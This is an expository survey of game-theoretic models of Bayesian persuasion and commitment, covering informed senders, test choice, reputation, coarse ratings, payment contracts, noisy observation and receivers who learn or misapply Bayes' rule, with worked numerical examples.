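When the receiver has many possible responses, the predictions for informed and uninformed senders can be opposites. Koessler and Skreta consider a lobbyist who wants a politician to choose the highest policy, but gains less from each further increase. As the available policies become more finely spaced, the uninformed lobbyist's best strategy approaches silence, while every interim-optimal strategy approaches full disclosure. For example, if the policy equals the politician's belief in the good state, the lobbyist's payoff is the square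 root of the policy, and the prior is 1/4, then silence would earn the lobbyist 0.5, while full disclosure earns 0.25 on average. The lobbyist would be better off if nobody could prove anything, because cheap talk conveys nothing here.

Proof has this power only if the receiver cannot ignore it. In Koessler and Skreta (2026), *Informed communication equilibrium*, an informed party chooses a system that collects unverified reports and sends out recommendations. The other players can ignore any system they did not expect. An outcome attainable through such communication can therefore be sustained if, for some belief the others might hold about the informed party, that party gets at least as much in every state as it would if nobody communicated.

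### When no test is conclusive

Perez-Richet shows that, if no available test can prove that the sender is the high type, any feasible test can be an equilibrium choice. The receiver can attribute every other choice to the low type, and then no result can change the receiver's belief, even if the test errs only once in a million times. The intuitive criterion does not rule out any of these equilibria, since both types would gain from any test if the receiver were sure that only the high type would choose it.

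Suppose 70 per cent of products are good, a buyer accepts a product if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, and only two tests exist.

| Test | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 90% |
| Strict | 95% | 5% |

A buyer who learns nothing from the seller's choice of test accepts products that pass and rejects those that fail, whichever test is used. Sellers can use either test in equilibrium. They all prefer the lenient one, but they may keep using the strict one if buyers would take a switch to the lenient one as a sign of a bad product.

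Perez-Richet applies three refinements, which all select the high type's best outcome, in this example the lenient test. The reasoning is that buyers should not assume a seller who switches to that test is hiding something, because sellers of good products would gain from switching even if buyers learned nothing from the switch itself.

Another common refinement, the *D1 criterion*, leads to the opposite conclusion. Under D1, the receiver attributes an unexpected choice to the type that would gain from it under the wider range of receiver responses. If everyone uses the lenient test and one seller switches to the strict one, that seller gains only if the buyer also accepts some products that fail. A seller of a good product would need the buyer to accept more than 60 per cent of failures, and a seller of a bad one almost 90 per cent. The buyer therefore attributes the switch to the seller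 of a good product and would accept the product whatever its result. Everyone would then want to switch, so the lenient equilibrium would collapse.

Both arguments are plausible, but buyers get very different information depending on which one holds. Perez-Richet also shows that when buyers are inclined to accept, making the best available test slightly more precise can move the selected outcome from the least informative test to the most informative one.

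### Senders who know only part of the truth

A firm launching new software probably knows better than its customers whether they will like it, but not for certain. *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund, 2014) studies a sender like this, with private evidence about whether the state is good or bad but no way to show it. The sender can choose any public test of the state, and its payoff rises continuously with the receiver's belief that the state is good.

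Hedlund finds that every equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion is either separating, so that the choice of test reveals the sender's private evidence, or fully disclosing, so that the test reveals the state. Senders with better evidence are more willing to choose precise tests because they expect better results.

Suppose a firm privately estimates the probability that its product is good at either 0.3 or 0.6, each equally likely, and its payoff is q(2 − q) when the buyer's posterior is q. This payoff is concave, so neither type of firm would offer a trial if the buyer knew its estimate. The pessimistic type would get 0.51 and the optimistic type 0.84. If the buyer does not know the estimate, the pessimistic type would copy any costless action that made it look optimistic.

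The optimistic firm therefore offers a trial that every good product and about 32 per cent of bad ones pass. A buyer who sees the trial starts from 0.6 and moves to 0.82 after a pass or 0 after a fail. The optimistic firm now expects about 0.71. The pessimistic firm would expect 0.51 from copying the trial, which is no better than offering none. The buyer gains information that neither firm would have provided if the firms' estimates had been public.

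Without the intuitive criterion, both firms could refuse to offer trials. The buyer's belief would stay at 0.45 and each firm would get about 0.70. The optimistic firm would not offer a trial if the buyer assumed that only pessimistic firms did. The criterion rules out this assumption because a pessimistic firm would lose by offering a trial even if the buyer thought it was optimistic.

The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017), uses the D1 criterion instead of the intuitive criterion and reaches the same main conclusion. If full disclosure is not the best strategy for every type, the sender reveals strictly more than it would if the receiver also had the sender's private evidence. In Perez-Richet's model, where the sender is fully informed and its payoff jumps at a single threshold, the types pool instead.

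Later work found separation under other conditions. In *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion*, Hedlund (2024) allows any finite number of states and obtains the key ordering of the sender's types when full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff under every shared prior. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) makes tests costly and finds a unique separating equilibrium under D1 if good news is not too costly to produce compared with bad news.

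### Whether knowledge helps the sender

The optimistic firm might wish it had chosen its trial before forming an estimate. Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove that private knowledge can never raise the sender's best average payoff if a fully informative test is available, because an uninformed sender could commit to a test that reveals just as much. This holds whatever the receiver believes after an unexpected choice.

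Private information can help the sender when the available tests are limited. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a defendant has a secret account in country A or country B, and the money is either legal or corrupt. All four combinations are equally likely. The judge convicts only if she is certain of guilt, and the prosecutor can investigate banks in only one country. Without private information, he picks the right country half the time and wins 25 per cent of cases. If he knows where the account is, he wins 50 per cent, even though the location is unrelated to guilt.

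Private knowledge cannot help the sender if, however the sender uses it to choose a test, some single available test is at least as informative as the knowledge and the chosen test combined. The bank example does not meet this condition, because no investigation of one country can match choosing the right country to investigate each time.

Knowledge that hurts one seller can help another. In Alonso and Câmara's second example, a retailer earns 10 from selling phone A or B and 12 from selling phone C. Some customers who suit A or B value it below its price, and the retailer can persuade some of them to buy if it groups them with customers who suit C. If its tests can measure customers' taste for A or B, but not both, hiring a salesperson who can spot which phone suits each customer raises its average profit from 5 to 7.4.

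If the retailer has a fully informative test, the same salesperson lowers its profit from 7.5 to 7.4. The salesperson will prove to a customer who suits C that C is the best choice, because this brings in 12 instead of 10. But the recommendations of A and B then become less convincing, and the retailer loses more profit from missed sales of those phones than it gains from selling C.

Alonso and Câmara follow Perez-Richet in requiring the receiver to accept proof. Apart from this, they allow the receiver to hold the most pessimistic beliefs about unexpected tests, which makes it easier to sustain the uninformed sender's strategy. Tighter limits on beliefs could therefore only increase the sender's loss from being informed. A sender who faces this loss may prefer to stay uninformed, provided the receiver can see that it has. For example, a prosecutor might avoid meeting a witness before the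 trial so that the judge knows he has not asked exploratory questions.

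## What makes a commitment believable

Staying uninformed helps a sender only if it also keeps to its strategy after seeing the results. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, gives the example of an estate agent who earns more when clients buy overpriced houses. The agent's best strategy includes admitting that some houses are overpriced, because otherwise clients would ignore every recommendation. But once the agent knows that a house is overpriced, admitting it loses a sale. A client who understands this needs some reason to think the agent will admit it anyway. That reason must come from something that binds the agent to the strategy and lets the client know what the strategy is.

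### Legal duties, fixed rules and public tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their commitment assumption is a reasonable approximation in several real settings, including the courtroom. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will also volunteer the evidence against the defendant, so he should disclose everything he finds.

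The ruling covers only what a prosecutor does with evidence he already has. The judge can't learn from it how often his investigation would have produced a "guilty" report about an innocent person, which she needs to know to interpret such a report. The ruling can also make him reveal more than his best strategy would. If an unexpected witness comes forward, he has to disclose evidence he would never have chosen to look for.

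Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a duty to report in full is unnecessary if the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran and he cannot forge the result. He would show her any "guilty" report, so she would take a missing report to mean "innocent", and he would gain nothing by hiding an "innocent" one. A duty to disclose therefore matters most when the judge doesn't know what the prosecutor has investigated, which is also when a breach is hardest to detect.

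A school can't avoid learning its pupils' marks, but it can publish a fixed rule for turning marks into grades. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a rating agency choosing a scoring procedure for hospitals. For the commitment to be believable, employers need to know the rule, and somebody has to be able to check the grades against the marks. Checking is easy if everyone with 70 or more gets an A, because a single wrong grade proves a breach. If the rule gives an A to a random third of the pupils with marks in the sixties, no single grade among them can prove a breach. Publishing the number of As doesn't solve this, because the school may gain by giving the same number of As to different pupils.

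Medical research comes closer to the model. Major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and companies must submit the designs of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Departing from the design invalidates the study. Readers therefore know what the test was, and the company cannot redesign it after seeing the data. But registration does not ensure that the company reports the results on time, as the missed deadlines described earlier show. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a sender who has run its best test does not want to generate more information. Hidden tests can change this, as in Dai and colleagues' model.

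When a soft drink maker runs a public taste test, or a software company offers a limited free version, the customer observes both the test and its result, so the company cannot conceal or distort the result afterwards. However, the company's choice of test may still reveal what it already knew, and it can use only strategies that a public test can carry out.

### Why randomising is hard to police

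A sender with no legal duty may still want future receivers to listen. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a seller who meets a new customer in each period. A third of his products are high quality and worth 3 to a customer, and the rest are low quality and worth 1. The price is 2, so customers buy if the probability of high quality is at least 1/2. The seller gets 1 from each sale. With commitment, he would recommend every high-quality product and half of the low-quality ones, and sell two-thirds of the time. In a single meeting without commitment, he would sell nothing.

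Suppose customers leave accurate public reviews, and the seller promises to be completely honest. If he recommends a low-quality product, the review exposes him, and later customers can ignore him for long enough to wipe out his gain. A patient seller therefore stays honest, so customers never have to punish him. He sells a third of the time.

Now suppose he promises to recommend half of his low-quality products. When a bad review appears, customers can't tell whether he was randomising as promised or cheating. If they let it pass, he will recommend every low-quality product. He will be willing to recommend some and warn customers about others only if each bad review costs him exactly 1 in future sales, which is what he gained from the misleading recommendation. Customers have to impose this loss even if he keeps his promise, so he profits only from high-quality products and his average payoff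 is 1/3, the same as from honesty.

Best and Quigley generalise this to any sender whose payoff depends only on the response. If feedback is public and accurate, the most a patient sender can get from a strategy is

Σ p(θ) × (the lowest payoff from any message the strategy uses in state θ).

A committed sender would get the average payoff in each state instead of the lowest. Best and Quigley conclude that, except in coincidental cases, repeated play gives the sender the full-commitment payoff only if the best committed strategy assigns a single message to each state.

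Such strategies are rarely best when the receiver has finitely many responses and the sender gains from persuasion, for the reason behind Kamenica and Lin's result. Repeated play does better when responses vary continuously. If customers chose how much to buy and the seller's payoff were q², he would do best by being completely honest, and accurate reviews could enforce that honesty.

Mistaken reviews lower even an honest seller's payoff. Suppose reviews are right 90 per cent of the time. A bad review must then reduce the seller's payoff by 1/0.9 = 1.11 to deter lying, and a tenth of his high-quality products get one by mistake. His average payoff from honesty falls to 1/3 × (1 − 0.1 × 1.11) = 0.296.

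The threat of punishment may also be weak when the same two parties keep meeting, because a breakdown in communication can hurt both of them. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, find that repeated advice can give the decision-maker her best possible payoff in some equilibrium, but no outcome close to it survives if the parties can renegotiate. The efficient outcomes that survive involve a compromise.

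### Records that hide the details

Best and Quigley's simplest remedy lets customers check the randomising afterwards. Before learning the quality of a product, the seller shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it without showing the customer. If the quality is low, he recommends the product on heads and warns her on tails. After deciding, she lifts the cup and records the coin with her review. A bad review with heads is allowed, but an accurate bad review with tails proves that he cheated. Best and Quigley suggest that a blockchain could serve the same purpose, since it can store information that nobody can alter and hide it until a set time.

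The coin doesn't fully solve the problem of inaccurate reviews, so Best and Quigley propose a website that collects the reviews and shows customers only whether the seller's current rating is good or bad. After a fixed number of reviews, the site counts the bad ones. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a while and customers ignore the seller.

Suppose the site tests the seller after every 10,000 products, reviews are 90 per cent accurate, and the seller recommends all his high-quality products and 45 per cent of the low-quality ones. He can expect about 3,030 bad reviews of recommended products, and chance will rarely move the total by more than 100. If the limit is 3,170, he will almost never fail by accident. Recommending everything would bring about 6,330 bad reviews, so he would certainly fail. A long test period therefore lets the site punish cheating while hardly ever punishing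 a seller who keeps to the strategy.

| What customers can see | Seller's payoff if reviews are accurate | Seller's payoff if reviews are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Every review | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| Every review and the coin | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Only a good or bad rating | Close to 0.667 | Close to 0.667 |

The rating works only if customers don't know the details behind it. Near the end of a test period, a seller with few bad reviews can recommend everything without risking his rating. If customers could see this, they would stop buying, and the site would again need to punish him for individual bad reviews to keep his recommendations useful. Customers who see only "good" don't know how close the next test is, so they judge his recommendations by their average reliability. The published version of the paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse public records can support,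 without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

A simpler rule would cap the share of products the seller may recommend. Lin and Liu's analysis of message frequencies suggests that this might be enough to make his commitment believable, because he wants every sale equally. But Best and Quigley point out that a seller who prefers money now to money later would recommend everything until he reached the cap, so customers would ignore him.

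Customers also have to trust the site. Best and Quigley argue that this requires less commitment than the original problem, because the site does not know the quality of the products. It can also publish the full history after each test so customers can check that it followed its rules. But a site that earns its fees from sellers may choose a lenient test. With accurate reviews, customers who see everything can get honest advice worth 1/3 to them on average, but they gain almost nothing under the rating that is best for the seller.

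Best and Quigley compare their model with a 2002 rule that made US brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 per cent to 51 per cent almost immediately and to 42 per cent by the following year, and share prices began to respond more strongly to these recommendations. This fits the theory, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

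### Reputation

Receivers may be unsure whether a sender is free to do as it likes. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes a firm that chooses between high and low effort while its customers choose between an expensive product and a cheap one. Customers want the expensive product only if the firm chooses high effort.

| Firm's payoff from | Customer buys expensive product | Customer buys cheap product |
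|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

In a single meeting, the firm makes a low effort, customers buy the cheap product, and the firm gets 1. Suppose instead that the firm meets a series of customers who observe its past effort and think there is a small chance that it is a committed firm, one that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate a committed one. In an equilibrium where nobody randomises, customers buy the expensive product until the first period in which they expect an ordinary firm to make a low effort. If the firm makes a high effort in that period, it may get 0, but customers then conclude that it is committed and buy the expensive product from then on.

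If the firm imitates, it therefore has at most one bad period. Because it can always choose to imitate, its average payoff in any such equilibrium is at least 2δ, where δ is the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. When δ is 0.95, this minimum is 1.9.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general bound of this kind for strategies that don't randomise. A sender who wants to persuade often needs to randomise, so receivers can't verify its strategy from a single message. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the analysis to such cases. If the observed outcomes are enough to identify the strategy statistically, a sufficiently patient player generally gets close to the full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Mailath explains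 that if customers expect ordinary and committed firms to behave differently, a firm that imitates the committed kind keeps producing evidence that it is committed. That evidence must eventually convince customers, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. This requires customers to have given the committed kind some positive probability at the start.

In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) examine how a sender would manage such a reputation. They think senders can rarely legally commit to randomising, but an institution such as the International Monetary Fund could become known for softening its reports to a certain degree. In their model, receivers think the sender may be a type that always reports good news truthfully and misreports bad news with a fixed probability.

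If customers think Best and Quigley's seller may be a kind that recommends 40 per cent of low-quality products, a patient seller can get nearly 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6 in every equilibrium. A seller who randomises must still be indifferent between misleading customers and warning them. Mathevet and colleagues show that changes in reputation can create this indifference, which reconciles the payoff with the earlier result. A misleading recommendation wins a sale but damages his reputation, and a warning loses the sale but improves it, so customers rarely need to ignore his recommendations.

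The seller behaves worse as his reputation improves. While his reputation is low, he warns customers less often as they trust him more. Once the probability that he is the partly honest kind reaches 5/6, he could recommend every low-quality product and customers would still buy, because they would expect a low-quality product to be recommended with probability 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. One bad review after such a recommendation would lower the probability that he is partly honest to 2/3. Mathevet and colleagues find that, in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a sender with a very high reputation lies with certainty.

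Mathevet and colleagues show that, for any fixed level of patience, the seller does not benefit from imitating a kind that misleads customers at a rate too close to the ideal full-commitment rate, unless his reputation is already extremely high. For customers to keep buying, he has to behave almost exactly like the kind he is imitating, so a truthful warning does little to improve his reputation. He then gets no more than he would with no reputation to build, which is 1/3 here.

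Reputations of this sort also tend not to last. Mailath reports that receivers who observe behaviour imperfectly generally learn what kind of player they face eventually. A patient player can still do well on average because this learning may take a long time.

Reputation can work even if receivers never learn the past states. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies receivers who see only the sender's past actions. As in the car-grading example, they can't detect a sender who swaps grades between cars while giving each grade just as often. The paper shows that the sender can still secure its full-commitment payoff if receivers can statistically distinguish the possible kinds of committed sender and every other way of matching the same messages to states would be worse for the sender. For some persuasion strategies, another matching would be equally good, but a small penalty for lying can break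 the tie.

### When nobody would keep a costly promise

Fudenberg and Levine's bound depends on receivers believing that some senders follow a fixed strategy regardless of their interests. Pei instead assumes that everyone knows no sender would keep a promise against its own interests. Senders in his model dislike lying to different degrees, and only the sender knows how much it dislikes lying. A recommendation that doesn't match the state lowers the sender's payoff by c, and persuading the receiver raises it by 1. If c is below 1, the sender would lie about a bad product to a receiver who would believe the lie.

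Suppose a third of products are good and the sender's lying cost, c, is 0.2. The sender's full-commitment payoff is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. If receivers knew c, the sender could get no more than 1/3, however patient it was. When c is private, the sender can imitate one with a higher lying cost, whom receivers therefore trust more. As the highest cost that receivers consider possible approaches 1, every patient sender's best equilibrium payoff approaches its full-commitment payoff. The sender with the highest cost has nobody more trustworthy to imitate, so it still gets no more than 1/3, but its full-commitment payoff is also close to 1/3.

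The possibility that some senders are very honest can hurt the others. If some sender would never lie, fairly honest senders can get the payoff from complete honesty by copying that sender, so they have no reason to help less honest senders avoid detection. Pei shows that this problem disappears if senders can also use a cheap-talk message at the start to say whether they are honest. Senders who claim to be honest must then always tell the truth, which makes the claim unattractive to the rest. Pei calls the main result a "proof of concept" because it covers only a special class of games.

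A sender might also build a reputation for doing whatever it announces. *A reputation for honesty* (2020) finds that this can secure a high payoff for a patient player if others are unsure which actions that player can currently take. Without that uncertainty, the player may do badly.

### Contracts and promised payments

Boleslavsky and Shadmehr list institutions, reputation, contracts, algorithms and smart contracts among the possible sources of commitment. An algorithm can apply a random rule even when the sender would prefer to depart from it, but it binds the sender only if the sender can't secretly change the code. Receivers also need to know the rule.

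A contract can set payments and leave the sender free to say anything. In Geffner (2026), *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, the parties fix payments before anyone learns the state. The payments depend on the receiver's response and on the state, which somebody verifies afterwards. A shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product proves defective, or a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair.

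Best and Quigley's seller could promise a refund of 0.5 on every low-quality product. A customer who knew nothing about the quality would then expect a payoff of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0, so she would be willing to buy. The seller would sell everything and get 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/3, the same as with commitment to messages. Customers would not need his advice about which products to avoid, because the refund would protect them against low quality.

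Geffner also shows how payments can support persuasion itself. Suppose the seller signs a contract that imposes a penalty of 1.1 for selling a low-quality product. A random draw that only he sees makes the penalty apply with probability 1/2. He warns customers about low-quality products when the penalty applies and recommends them when it doesn't. Customers who know the contract but not the draw believe a recommended product is of high quality with probability exactly 1/2, so they buy it. The seller makes a sale two-thirds of the time and never pays the penalty. The draw has the same role as the coin in the cup, but the contract replaces the threat of lost future sales, so a single meeting is enough.

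Geffner proves that such lotteries can always give the sender its Bayesian persuasion payoff, even if the penalties go to a third party instead of the receiver. The result requires reliable verification of the state, an enforceable lottery and a sender who can pay whatever it promises. It also relies on a favourable equilibrium, as Bayesian persuasion usually does.

If both parties can promise payments, the order of their promises matters. Each party chooses payments to raise its own payoff, so it may steer the other towards an outcome with a smaller combined payoff in order to get a larger share of it. Geffner compares the possible orders by the combined payoff each produces.

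| Who commits to payments first | Worst equilibrium | Is there always an equilibrium with the highest possible total? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Total is at least what the best single response, made in every state, would give | No |
| Receiver | Total can be lower than in the worst equilibrium without payments | Yes |
| Both at once | Total can be lower than in every equilibrium without payments | No |

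## When the receiver must learn the strategy or misreads it

Contracts, records and reputations can bind a sender to a strategy, but the sender gains from this only if the receiver knows the strategy and draws the right conclusions from it. A judge who doesn't know the prosecutor's error rates, or who misapplies them, may respond quite differently from the judge in the Bayesian persuasion example.

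### A commitment seen through noise

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with the point that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even a slight chance of error in what the other side learns can destroy the commitment's value.

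His example has no hidden state. A leader takes an action, and a follower sees a report of that action and responds. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, which could describe two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
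| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms chose at the same time, the leader would hold back, because it earns 1 more that way whatever the follower does. The follower would produce the normal amount, and each firm would get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its action, the leader does better by expanding, because the follower's best response is then to produce little, which gives the leader 5.

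Now suppose the report is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader will expand must treat any report that it held back as an error, because no evidence can move a belief that starts at 1. She therefore produces little whatever the report. But the leader can then hold back and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one where the leader holds back and gets 4, as if it had not moved first. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

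The prosecutor has the same problem if the judge's account of his investigation is even slightly unreliable, so that any design might be mistaken for any other. If she is sure which investigation he will choose, she will attribute any surprising account to error, so he could switch to an investigation that accuses everybody. Unless he randomises over investigations, the only outcomes that remain possible are those he could reach by cheap talk, which would win him no convictions.

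Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. They showed that, when the noise is small, his game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. With 1 per cent noise, the leader expands 99 per cent of the time in this equilibrium. A report that it held back is then as likely to be a false report of an expansion (0.99 × 0.01) as a true report of holding back (0.01 × 0.99). The follower is indifferent after such a report and produces little 49 per cent of the time. This makes the leader indifferent too, since it gets 4.99 from either action.

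Turocy also calculates a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely expands. The equilibrium with frequent expansion exists as long as reports are right at least three-quarters of the time, and at that limit the leader still gets 4.5. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with more players. They show that, except for coincidental payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise.

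Huck and Müller tested the two predictions, including the seemingly odd one that a leader holds back exactly as often as reports are wrong. They had students play a similar game for five rounds against changing opponents. When reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders took the committed action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. Play moved away from Bagwell's outcome as the students gained experience. The experiment provides much less evidence on whether followers randomise as the theory requires, because only one report was wrong in the 100 plays with a 1 per cent error rate.

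*The Fragility of Commitment* replaces the noise with a small cost of observing the leader, and finds that commitment loses its value in many standard games. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to look, so the leader has no reason to take that action. In the example of the two firms, randomising can solve this problem too. If looking costs 0.01, the leader can expand 99 per cent of the time while the follower looks half the time and otherwise produces little, and the leader gets 5. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational.

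### Learning the strategy by counting

A sender who uses the same strategy many times gives the receiver more evidence than one unreliable report does. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study a fully committed sender and a receiver who has to learn the strategy from experience. In each round, the receiver sees a message, responds and then finds out the state. To interpret a message, she counts how often each state occurred in earlier rounds with that message. If she has seen 20 defendants with a "guilty" report and 12 of them were guilty, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.6 the next time she sees that report. In the model, she starts with one past case of each message.

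Suppose the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Probine and colleagues show that in round k the sender's expected loss, compared with facing a receiver who knows the strategy, is at most

Σ √(P(m)/k) × ν(m)/d(m),

summed over the messages. P(m) is the probability of message m. The randomness of the state after m is

ν(m) = √(Σ q(θ | m)(1 − q(θ | m))),

which is zero if m reveals the state. The last term, d(m), is the distance between the correct posterior and the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between her correct response and another one.

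The bound comes from the probability that the receiver responds wrongly. She responds wrongly to a message m only if her estimate is off by at least d(m). After h cases of m, her expected error is at most ν(m)/√h, and by round k she has seen about kP(m) cases. Dividing the expected error by d(m) limits the probability of a wrong response to m. Multiplying by P(m), the probability that m occurs, gives the message's contribution to the loss.

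Because k appears under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Misreading a message with a high P(m) does more damage, but the receiver also learns its meaning faster. Since the probabilities of the messages must sum to 1, the sum of their square roots is largest when there are many equally common messages. Eight equally common messages make the bound twice as large as two would, if the other terms stay the same.

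Randomness matters because a message that almost always means the same thing takes few cases to learn. The distance d(m) determines how accurate the receiver's estimate has to be. If the correct posterior is exactly at the point where she switches response, d(m) is zero and the bound is infinite, so it gives no assurance.

The prosecutor's best investigation has this flaw because it leaves the judge indifferent after every "guilty" report. The table shows his average conviction rate with this investigation and with three more accurate ones. All four produce a "guilty" report for every guilty defendant. The judge estimates the probability of guilt by counting and convicts if it is at least 0.5.

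| Share of innocent defendants accused | Correct posterior after "guilty" | Convictions if the judge knows the strategy | Convictions in round 20 | Convictions in round 100 | Convictions in round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 2/7 | 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| 1/7 | 0.75 | 40% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| None | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Under the textbook investigation, half of the defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty. The share in the judge's records is therefore below 0.5 in about half of all possible histories, and in those she acquits. More cases bring her estimate closer to 0.5 but don't make it more likely to be high enough for her to convict. In the long run the prosecutor wins 30 per cent of cases, the same share he could have won from the start by revealing everything.

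If he accuses 2/7 of innocent defendants instead, he gives up 10 percentage points against a judge who knows the strategy but gains 15 against one who has been counting for 100 rounds. The bound here allows for a loss of 35 points in round 100, while the actual loss is about 3, so it is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting how well one will do.

The flaw is common because a committed sender who gains from persuasion generally leaves the receiver indifferent between actions after some messages, so even a small error in her estimate can change what she does.

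### What a learnable strategy looks like

Probine and colleagues try two ways of designing strategies for receivers who count. One simulates such receivers and repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise the sender's payoff in a chosen round. The other designs the strategy for a receiver who knows it but sometimes picks an inferior response, especially when two responses are almost equally good. This moves the posteriors away from the switching points and requires no simulation. In a test with four states, simulation worked best for up to about 300 rounds, and the other method did well after that.

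They also simulate a city planner who sends alerts about 20 possible incidents. Visitors want to be near the centre but away from the incident, while the planner cares only about keeping them far from it. Almost all the value of the textbook strategy comes from four alerts. A strategy designed for visitors with 100 rounds of experience relies on only two, and makes the visitors' best destination stand out more clearly from the next best. Using fewer alerts gives up some of the control the planner would have over visitors who fully understood the strategy, so it makes less sense once visitors have had time to learn.

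Learning a strategy for sending messages can take more data than learning a strategy for taking actions. Probine and colleagues show this with a family of games that have n equally likely states. The receiver chooses a response that can benefit the sender only if one state seems most likely and every other state seems to have a probability of at least 1/(2(n − 1)). The sender's best strategy uses n messages equally often. Each message gives one state a probability of 1/2 and every other state exactly the minimum, so the sender gets nothing if the receiver slightly underestimates any of those other states.

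The number of rounds must grow at least as fast as n⁴ for the sender to come within 1/n of the payoff it would get against a receiver who knows the strategy. In a *Stackelberg game* with matching payoffs, where a leader commits to a probability for each of its actions and there is no hidden state, a number of rounds proportional to n³ log n is enough. Doubling n from 10 to 20 multiplies n⁴ by 16 but n³ log n by only about 10. The receiver needs more rounds because it must learn a separate posterior for each message, and each message appears in only one round in n, while the follower in a Stackelberg game learns about the same distribution every round. Both results are growth rates for games built to be hard, so we can't infer from them how many rounds a typical receiver would need.

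The counting model also assumes that the receiver always finds out the state. A buyer who rejects a product may never learn whether it was good, and a court may never learn whether a convicted defendant was innocent.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, deal with this by letting a trusted body publish a sample of past messages with the true states. As in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the sender's rule binds only with some probability. The receiver sees neither the rule nor whether it was binding. She can learn only the combined frequencies from the sample, χπ + (1 − χ)σ in the notation used earlier for credibility, but these are all she needs. For example, an investigation that accuses 2/7 of innocent defendants, with interference a fifth of the time, produces the same reports as one that accuses 3/7 without interference.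 A judge could not tell them apart even with a large sample, but a "guilty" report means the same in both cases.

Zhang and Li require the receiver's posterior to be checked against the sample before the sender may communicate. If every recommendation is still best for her given the sample, there is an equilibrium in which she follows them all. A large sample will probably pass this check if each recommendation is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, but this is not true of the textbook investigation. The sender must also be unable to influence the sample, because otherwise it could behave well until the sample was complete.

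### Receivers who misapply Bayes' rule

A receiver who knows the strategy may still update badly. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the envelope method can handle many of the errors psychologists have described. They use a *distortion function*, D, which turns the correct posterior q into the belief D(q) that the receiver acts on. The sender still plots its expected payoff against q, but calculates it using the receiver's response at D(q). The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, so the best payoff from sending messages is still the height of the concave envelope at the prior.

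The method works only if D is the same for every strategy. De Clippel and Zhang show that this is true exactly when the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the relative probabilities of that message in the different states, not on the message's overall frequency or on the other messages the sender might have sent.

Several common errors meet this condition. *Conservative* receivers move only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Others start from the wrong prior, or update correctly but give too much weight to small probabilities when choosing a response. The condition fails for receivers who stop paying attention when a strategy has too many possible messages. It also fails for *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, because the receiver's belief then depends on how the sender divides the evidence.

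A rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980 covers several errors at once:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. A receiver with α below 1 gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. If β is below 1, she underreacts to evidence.

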